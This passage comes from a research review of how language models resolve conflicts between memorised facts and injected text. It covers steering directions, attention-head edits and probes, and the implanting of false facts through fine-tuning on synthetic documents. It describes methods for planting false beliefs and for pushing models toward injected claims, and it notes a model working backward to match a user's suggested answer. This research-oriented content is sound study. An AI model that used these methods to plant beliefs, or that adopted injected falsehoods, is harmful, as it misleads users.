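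Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream after every layer, to see when one answer begins to score higher than the other. Across their model families, with up to 32 billion parameters, the scores for the two capitals separated decisively only in the second half of the network. However, the network may have settled on a source earlier, since the logit lens shows only when an answer becomes readable as a word.

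### Recognising the subject

Ferrando and colleagues looked for an internal sign that a model knows a subject. They asked Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the residual stream as a combination of a few directions drawn from a large set.

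Some directions were active almost exclusively on known subjects, and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one direction responds to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine". Both work for all four types of subject, and the directions that best separate known from unknown subjects are in the middle layers. The "unknown" directions were also more active, and the "known" ones less active, on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff.

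Ferrando and colleagues used activation steering to test whether these directions affect behaviour. This method adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs. Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.

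The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The edit was also forceful, since the added numbers were about twice as large as the residual stream. But the directions, which the researchers had found in the model with only pre-training, still controlled refusals after post-training. Post-training therefore seems to have reused an existing signal.

In 2025, Anthropic described a similar mechanism in its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features (directions with a recognisable meaning) is active by default. When the user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing suppresses these features, and Claude says it has no record of him. If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, known-entity features suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "Basketball".

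When Anthropic's researchers activated the known-entity features on the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport. When they inhibited the "known answer" features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified". Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the Jordan question. The edits also had to be large compared with normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

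A model can also recognise a subject without knowing the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated several of the known-entity features, and when the researchers inhibited these enough, Claude declined to answer.

A different signal may be closer to confidence in a particular answer. In Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a direction that is active on text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It separated the model's correct answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 73%.

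### From declining to answer to following the text

All of these edits change whether a model answers or declines. The prompts contain no document that contradicts the stored answer, so the results don't show that the same signals determine how much weight a model gives injected text.

They could plausibly do so through attention. In Gemma 2 2B, the heads that extract facts attend more to a known subject than to an unknown one, and adding the "unknown" direction lowers this attention even for a known subject. On the prompt about Poland, adding it would weaken the answer "Warsaw" and might leave "London" ahead. But a head that copies "London" presumably has to match "Poland" in the question to "Poland" in the false sentence, so adding the direction might weaken both answers.

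Anthropic's closest experiment to a conflict between memory and context involves arithmetic. The user gave Claude 3.5 Haiku two problems and suggested an answer to each. The first required a square root that the model could compute, and it got the right result whatever the user suggested. The second required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly, and it worked backwards from the suggested answer and consistently arrived at it.

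This is consistent with the idea that injected claims carry more weight where the model has no firm answer of its own. But the evidence covers only two problems, and the researchers did not test whether known-entity features were involved. Their method also doesn't trace what directs a model's attention, so they could not explain why the model used the suggestion at all.

A direct test would add the "known" or "unknown" direction at the subject's position in a conflict prompt, then measure both the adoption rate and the refusal rate. A random direction of the same size would be the control. Blocking attention between the subject and the injected text could help separate weaker recall from weaker copying. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) applies this kind of block to conflicts between memory and context, cutting the connection in every layer up to a chosen one.

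### Turning single heads up and down

To study the competition between memory and context, Yu and colleagues estimated how much each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B contributed to the margin between the capital city the model had memorised and the one given in the context. They used 200 prompts, and the model had answered half of them from memory and half from the context. They then chose one "memory head", which consistently favoured the memorised answer, and one "in-context head", which favoured the answer in the context, and multiplied the output of each by a constant.

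For the memory head, the most effective constant was −0.7, which reverses the head's contribution instead of just removing it. Suppose that the logit for "Warsaw" is 1 higher than the logit for "London", and that the memory head contributes 2 to that margin. If later layers don't react to the change, multiplying the head's output by −0.7 changes its contribution to −1.4 and the margin to −2.4. "London" is then about 11 times as probable as "Warsaw".

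Across the full set of prompts, this edit raised the share of injected answers from 26% to 86.2% (88% in the paper's abstract) and cut the share of stored answers from 43% to 4%. Pushing the model towards its memory was harder, and amplifying the memory head raised the share of stored answers only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that editing attention may not be enough for this, because feed-forward layers hold much of the stored knowledge.

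Reversing the memory head stopped the model's choice from depending on how common the country's name was, while amplifying the in-context head left this frequency effect in place. This suggests that in Pythia-1.4B, frequency mainly affects how strongly the model recalls the fact, rather than how it reads the false sentence. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model gave the injected answer 86% of the time, which left little room for any pattern to show.

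The memory head is also specialized, with weights that promote geographical words in general. The edit failed on CounterFact, a dataset covering many kinds of facts, where it lowered the shares of both stored and injected answers and raised the share of invalid ones.

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found a more basic problem with labelling heads this way. Using ParaConflict, they showed that memory heads and context heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. They call this a superposition of memory and context, because the same component can carry both. The effect of editing several heads together is also not necessarily the sum of the effects of editing each one separately.

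A label such as "memory head" therefore describes how a head behaves on a particular set of prompts. The earlier sum still holds for any single prompt, but its terms can change sign from one prompt to the next. To deal with this, Li and colleagues developed JuICE, a method that runs the model twice on each prompt and can steer it towards memory or context without further training. They report better results than earlier methods across 11 datasets and six model architectures.

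Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Pythia-2.8B adopted the false capital far more often when unrelated prose separated the false sentence from the question than when the sentence came directly before it. Fouilhé and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the simplest account of induction heads, in which they favour recent text and a false sentence should have the most effect directly before the question.

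Text in the context may also interfere with a model's recall of a stored answer, even when it doesn't offer a competing one. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which models that had read a passage disregarded their trained answer in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant.

### A single direction for choosing the source

Heads carry particular answers, but a network could also contain a more general signal for which source to use. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for one in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They gave models the same false passage and question twice, once with an instruction to ignore the context and once with an instruction to use only the context. A pair counted as correct only if the model answered both prompts correctly, so a model that always followed the context would score zero.

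They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on this task. Then they substituted the output of its attention heads at the final position on one prompt into the run on the other. Doing this in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction, yet the injected answer had a low probability until after layer 24 of 32. The model therefore seems to select which source to use before it loads the answer, which is consistent with the late separation under the logit lens.

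Next, they searched for one direction, u, that carries the choice at layer 16. To set it by hand, they changed the residual stream h at the final position to

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

The subtraction removes the component of h along u, and the last term replaces it with a chosen value c, which was 6 for the context and −6 for memory. The part of h at right angles to u stayed the same.

When Minder and colleagues removed the instruction and set only this number, the fine-tuned model answered 83% of pairs correctly, compared with 95% when it had the instruction and no edit. Using the same direction, the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama answered 73% correctly, despite having no training on the task. The version that had only been pre-trained scored 0% with the edit and no examples, but with the edit and ten worked examples in the prompt, it scored higher than the fine-tuned model. They found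 comparable directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

The direction worked best when the model could copy the answer from the context. Models were generally worse when they had to use a false claim in a further calculation, such as working out (5 + 1)/2 when the context said that 5 + 1 = 8.

Minder and colleagues found that models whose value along u differed more between the two instructions also did the task better, with a correlation of 0.908. A larger limitation for the question of familiarity is that they did not test whether this value also changes when the subject is obscure, the claim is implausible or the wording is odd. Researchers could measure the value on conflict prompts with no instruction and check whether it predicts how often the model adopts the context's claim, among subjects that the model knows equally well. If so, the value would be a candidate for an internal counterpart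 of r, the source reliability in the ideal reader's formula.

A model's internal activity predicts whether it will answer from memory or from the context. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) had four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, read a false statement, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", and then an unfinished sentence about the same fact. They trained probes on the models' internal activity for seven groups of relations, then tested whether the probes could predict, for an eighth, which source the model would use to complete the sentence.

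The best probe, on Pythia-1.4B, predicted the outcome correctly 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It used activations at the words that expressed the relation in the unfinished sentence, but the outcome was already partly predictable at the false answer. A probe shows only a correlation, and this one might detect how well the model has learned about the subject. Tighidet and colleagues also chose false answers to which the model assigned especially low probability, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of plausibility.

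It is uncertain whether larger models settle conflicts in the same way. The experiments with head edits, the single direction and the probes all used models with at most 9 billion parameters. The 2026 logit-lens results cover models with up to 32 billion, but they come from observing the competition without intervening in it. Most of the commercial models that Jeripity Venkata tested adopted a bare false sentence almost every time, however famous the subject, so competition based on the strength of recall may seldom determine their answers to such prompts.

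### Context as evidence, steering as a change of prior

In their work on belief dynamics, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) treat context as evidence and activation steering as a change of prior, meaning the probabilities before the evidence arrives. Applied to the ideal reader from the first section, this idea gives

log odds for the injected answer = log(q/p) + s + log L

The first term is the prior, s is the shift that steering causes, and L is the factor by which one sentence from the source multiplies the odds. When s is zero, the equation is the ideal reader's formula in logarithms. The ideal reader's formula has no term like s because only evidence should change an ideal reader's odds.

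For the well-known subject in the earlier table, the prior term is −6.8 and log L is 7.55, which gives odds of 2.1 for the injected answer. A small edit that lowers the log odds by 1 reduces the odds to 0.78, and the reader returns to the stored answer. For the little-known subject, the same edit reduces the odds from 19 to 7, and the reader still adopts the injected answer.

Minder and colleagues' edit looks more like a change in r than a change of prior, because it makes the model use or ignore the text whatever the text claims. Researchers could test this by repeating the edit with one, two and four independent documents that agree. A change of prior would shift the log odds by the same amount however many documents there were, while lowering r from 0.95 to 0.5 would reduce them by 2.9 with one document and by 5.9 with two.

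*Entity recognition as a selective modulator of in context*, an exploratory LessWrong post, makes a similar comparison. Llama 3.1 8B received a description of the suspected source of a disease outbreak and a yes-or-no question about whether the information justified public health action. Naming the suspect Mary Mallon, the historical "Typhoid Mary", raised the log odds of "yes" compared with near-miss spellings such as "Mary Mallan". The increase was largest when the lab result was positive and smallest when it was negative, whereas a change in the prior alone would have raised the log odds by the same amount in every scenario.

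So recognising the name affected how much the evidence in the prompt changed the answer. But this is one name in one small model, and nothing in the prompt contradicted a stored answer. An ideal reader might also combine the clues this way, because a positive test is more alarming in someone with a history of spreading typhoid.

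## Facts added by further training

A developer can also inject a fact by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on documents or examples that state the fact. This changes the model's weights, which can then store the fact. How well the fact fits the model's earlier training could affect how much fine-tuning the model needs to learn it, and how much that fine-tuning changes the model's answers to other questions.

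### Facts the model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted true facts by how reliably PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model with only pre-training, could already recall them. They asked about each fact with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They called a fact "highly known" if the most probable answer was always correct, "maybe known" if it was sometimes correct, and "weakly known" if only random samples were ever correct. If all 170 answers were wrong, the fact was "unknown". One unknown fact was that a place called Benedict is in Hubbard County.

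They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size that differed in how many unknown facts they contained. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on other questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as it learned the rest. The table shows the results when every training example came from one category.

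| Training examples | All test questions, near the peak | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known facts, near the peak | Highly known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

None of the test questions was in the training set, so learning unknown facts led the model to give wrong answers about facts it had known very well. The damage grew roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned:

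accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points. With such a set, accuracy fell from 43.0% near the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. The same pattern appeared on questions about kinds of facts absent from the training data.

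The harm seems to come from training the model to give answers it has no basis for, rather than from the obscure subjects themselves. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8% throughout training. But near peak performance the model answered only 59% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% for the model trained on the real answers. Stopping training early or removing the unknown examples also avoided most of the harm. The researchers tested only one model, and only on short factual questions.

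### Surprising texts and unrelated answers

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied how learning a single text affects unrelated answers. Their dataset, Outlandish, contains 1,320 short texts written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, each with one of 12 keywords that name colours, places, jobs or foods. The texts range from true statements to shuffled words, with exaggerations and falsehoods in between. One makes absurd claims about hurricanes and ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion.

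They trained a model on one text at a time, inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data. After learning the hurricane text, a model also gave "vermilion" as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. To measure this spill-over, they compared the keyword's probability before and after training on a set of prompts with the same theme:

priming score = average of [ P after(keyword | prompt) / P before(keyword | prompt) ]

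If training raises "vermilion" from 0.001 to 0.02 after "The color of the sand typically is", that prompt contributes 20 to the average.

Of eight simple properties of the texts, the best predictor of spill-over was the model's probability, before training, for the keyword at its place in the text. Spill-over was common when this probability was below about one in a thousand and slight when it was higher. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. All 110 texts with the same keyword share the same prompts and starting probabilities, so the pattern doesn't arise just because the score is a ratio.

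For the 48 texts with the most spill-over, the researchers added intermediate explanations that made the keyword less surprising while keeping the content. Median spill-over fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in the Gemma and Llama models, which supports a causal link between the keyword's surprise and spill-over. The models still learned the original text. In PaLM 2, adding explanations worked better than rewording the text or adding its logical consequences.

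### Why surprise can have a larger effect

The usual training loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The gradient, or the rate at which the loss changes with a token's score, is p − 1 for the correct token, so a training step pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p.

The push is 0.1 when p is 0.9, 0.9 when p is 0.1, and almost exactly 1 when p is 0.00001, so a single step pushes a rare token and an extremely rare one almost equally. The difference builds up over many steps, because the push stays strong until the token becomes probable. To give the token a probability of one half, training must raise its score, relative to the others, by log((1 − p)/p). This increase is 2.2 from a starting probability of 0.1 and 11.5 from 0.00001, which may also help explain why Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts took longer to learn.

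The same weights also produce answers in other contexts. As a simplification, suppose that training changes only w, the list of weights that scores "vermilion" in the last step of the network. The score is w · h, where h is the residual stream for the current context. With a step size of η, one step adds η(1 − p)h to w, which raises the score in another context h′ by

η(1 − p)(h · h′)

If h · h′ is a fifth of h · h, the other context receives a fifth of the increase. A keyword that started with a probability of 0.00001 gains 2.3 in log-odds there, which multiplies its odds by about 10. One that started at 0.1 gains 0.44, which multiplies its odds by about 1.6. Contexts on another theme should have a smaller h · h′, and Sun and colleagues found much less spill-over into them.

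This calculation is standard mathematics and does not come from their paper, which does not explain the mechanism. It predicts that spill-over should increase gradually, with no threshold at one in a thousand, and that the texts whose keywords gain the most in their own context should spill over the most. During the first five training steps, the second prediction held for PaLM 2 but not for Llama or Gemma.

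### Plausible and implausible facts

A model can overuse the word "vermilion" without accepting that joy is vermilion. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model treats an implanted claim like the facts it learned in pre-training. For each of 24 false facts in four classes, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic articles, papers and other documents that presented the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

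| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the cutoff | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The first tests were of generality, meaning whether a model uses an implanted fact in related tasks. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The models generally used the implanted facts, though less reliably when the fact was blatantly false.

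The researchers tested the robustness of the added facts by telling the models that they had been trained on something false, asking them to find errors in a text that stated the added fact, and having another model argue against it. Most of the plausible facts survived, while egregiously false ones often did not. The model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Asking a Qwen3 model to reason for longer before answering made almost no difference.

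The third test checked whether implanted facts resemble genuine knowledge inside the model. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, including the implanted falsehoods. They then tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes missed all five false events from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it, but detected most of the less plausible falsehoods. Detection doesn't prove that the model treats a claim as false, because one probe relied partly on features that respond to how ordinary a text is, and the synthetic documents expressed surprise more often than web pages do.

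Slocum and colleagues also found that the model's own probabilities predicted how well training would work. The probability that the model gave to the false answers in multiple-choice questions before this training explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted this less well.

Less plausible facts also needed more training. Models usually began to give the false answers after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Ten thousand documents were enough for high scores on direct questions about subtle falsehoods and events before the cutoff, but adding more continued to help with egregious falsehoods. Results for events after the cutoff are harder to interpret, because the true events were often surprising and the model already tended to favour the false versions before this further training.

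Slocum and colleagues tested Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that implanted facts held equally well or better in larger models. Training on synthetic conversations implanted facts especially well in GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tested.

### Learning which sources to absorb

Training can also teach a model which documents to rely on in later training. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on definitions that assigned random aliases to famous people, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings. One string always marked definitions that agreed with the answers, which would describe xyz as a queen, and the other always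 marked definitions that disagreed with them.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions of new aliases. The model then answered questions about those aliases better when the definitions carried the reliable marker. The difference was small on ordinary questions and larger when the researchers asked directly for the person's name. The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so the marker affected how much the model used the content elsewhere, not how well it memorised the definitions.

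Familiarity cannot explain this, because both markers were equally common in training. In one test, the model used definitions with a new marker better than those with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain that result, and it reversed when they combined the two stages.

They suggest that the first stage aligns the gradients of reliable definitions with those of the questions they help to answer. One training step on a definition changes the loss on a question by approximately

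−η (gradient for the definition · gradient for the question)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step also makes the correct answer to the question more likely. The gradients were better aligned for new definitions with the reliable marker, even before the model had trained on them. The researchers don't consider this a conclusive explanation.

In the Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B, but all of these experiments used artificial data.

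A later test on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, found no similar effect with realistic signs of credibility. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to attribute the false facts to well-known institutions, invented ones or none, and found no clear difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the implanted facts somewhat on some tests. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who first trained their model on examples in which the marker perfectly predicted reliability. Llama had only what it had learned about institutions from ordinary text. The source may also matter little when thousands of documents all agree.

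### Training compared with the context

Slocum and colleagues also put the same false facts in a system prompt, using the most effective of 20 versions. The prompted model used the facts widely in related tasks, much as the trained models did, but often abandoned them when challenged. Both methods worked less well when the facts were implausible. This agrees with the earlier finding that many models are less likely to adopt a claim from a passage when it is wildly wrong.

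Both context and further training probably change a model's answers more easily when the subject is obscure. In Pythia and at least some other models, context more easily changes answers about little-known countries than about well-known ones. In *Believe It or Not*, where every new claim is false, claims that contradict firmly established knowledge are harder to implant through further training. Gekhman and colleagues found that models are slow to learn unknown facts, but they compared these with facts that agreed with what the model had already learned. Their result is therefore not directly comparable with the experiments on context, which used false claims about both well-known and obscure subjects.

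The channels differ more in how much effort it takes to add a fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) used invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled. A model that had not been trained on these facts gave at least roughly correct answers to 91% of questions when the fact was in its prompt, and to 4% when it was not. When they instead trained Qwen3-4B on 20 facts in sequence, with 24 varied examples per fact, it could afterwards answer only 46% of questions about the first 19, under a stricter standard. When the training repeated the same statement in two formats, it could answer only 1%. A fair test of familiarity in training therefore has to keep the variety of the documents constant.

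Training and prompting differ most clearly for false facts about events after the model's training cutoff. These are among the easiest false facts to implant by training, but Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found them hard to convey through a prompt as if they were the model's own knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact in a special tag at the start, so that the model would treat any new fact in the tag as something it already knew. They counted a response only if it used the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, 9% of the original model's responses counted, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

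This model scored close to models trained separately on each fact when asked about a fact's consequences, except when the fact concerned an event after the cutoff. It tended to cite the prompt as its source for those events, since it had no earlier knowledge of them. That lowers the score but doesn't mean the model rejected the claim. Naming the source would usually be the better response in an ordinary assistant.

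Warnings about reliability also seem to matter less in training than in context, where wording such as "my brother believes" makes a model less likely to adopt a false claim. Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every training document saying it was meant to make models believe something false. An ideal reader would not update on such documents. The notice weakened the model's belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others, although the model easily recognised the notice when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. However, training on conversations in which the model had instructions to *pretend* that a fact was true did not implant the fact.

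Surprise is more strongly linked to spill-over in training than in context. When Sun and colleagues put the Outlandish texts in the prompt, the keyword's probability was a much weaker predictor of spill-over than it was in training, though the link still appeared for some keywords, such as "electrician". Unfamiliar context can still have wide effects. For example, long lists of statements about made-up cities led models to stop accepting true statements about real ones.

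Repeating a trained-in fact in the system prompt can strengthen or weaken the effect of the training. When Slocum and colleagues gave their trained models a system prompt asserting the same false fact, the models became slightly more likely to give the implanted answer for subtle falsehoods and events before the cutoff, but markedly less likely to give it for egregious falsehoods.
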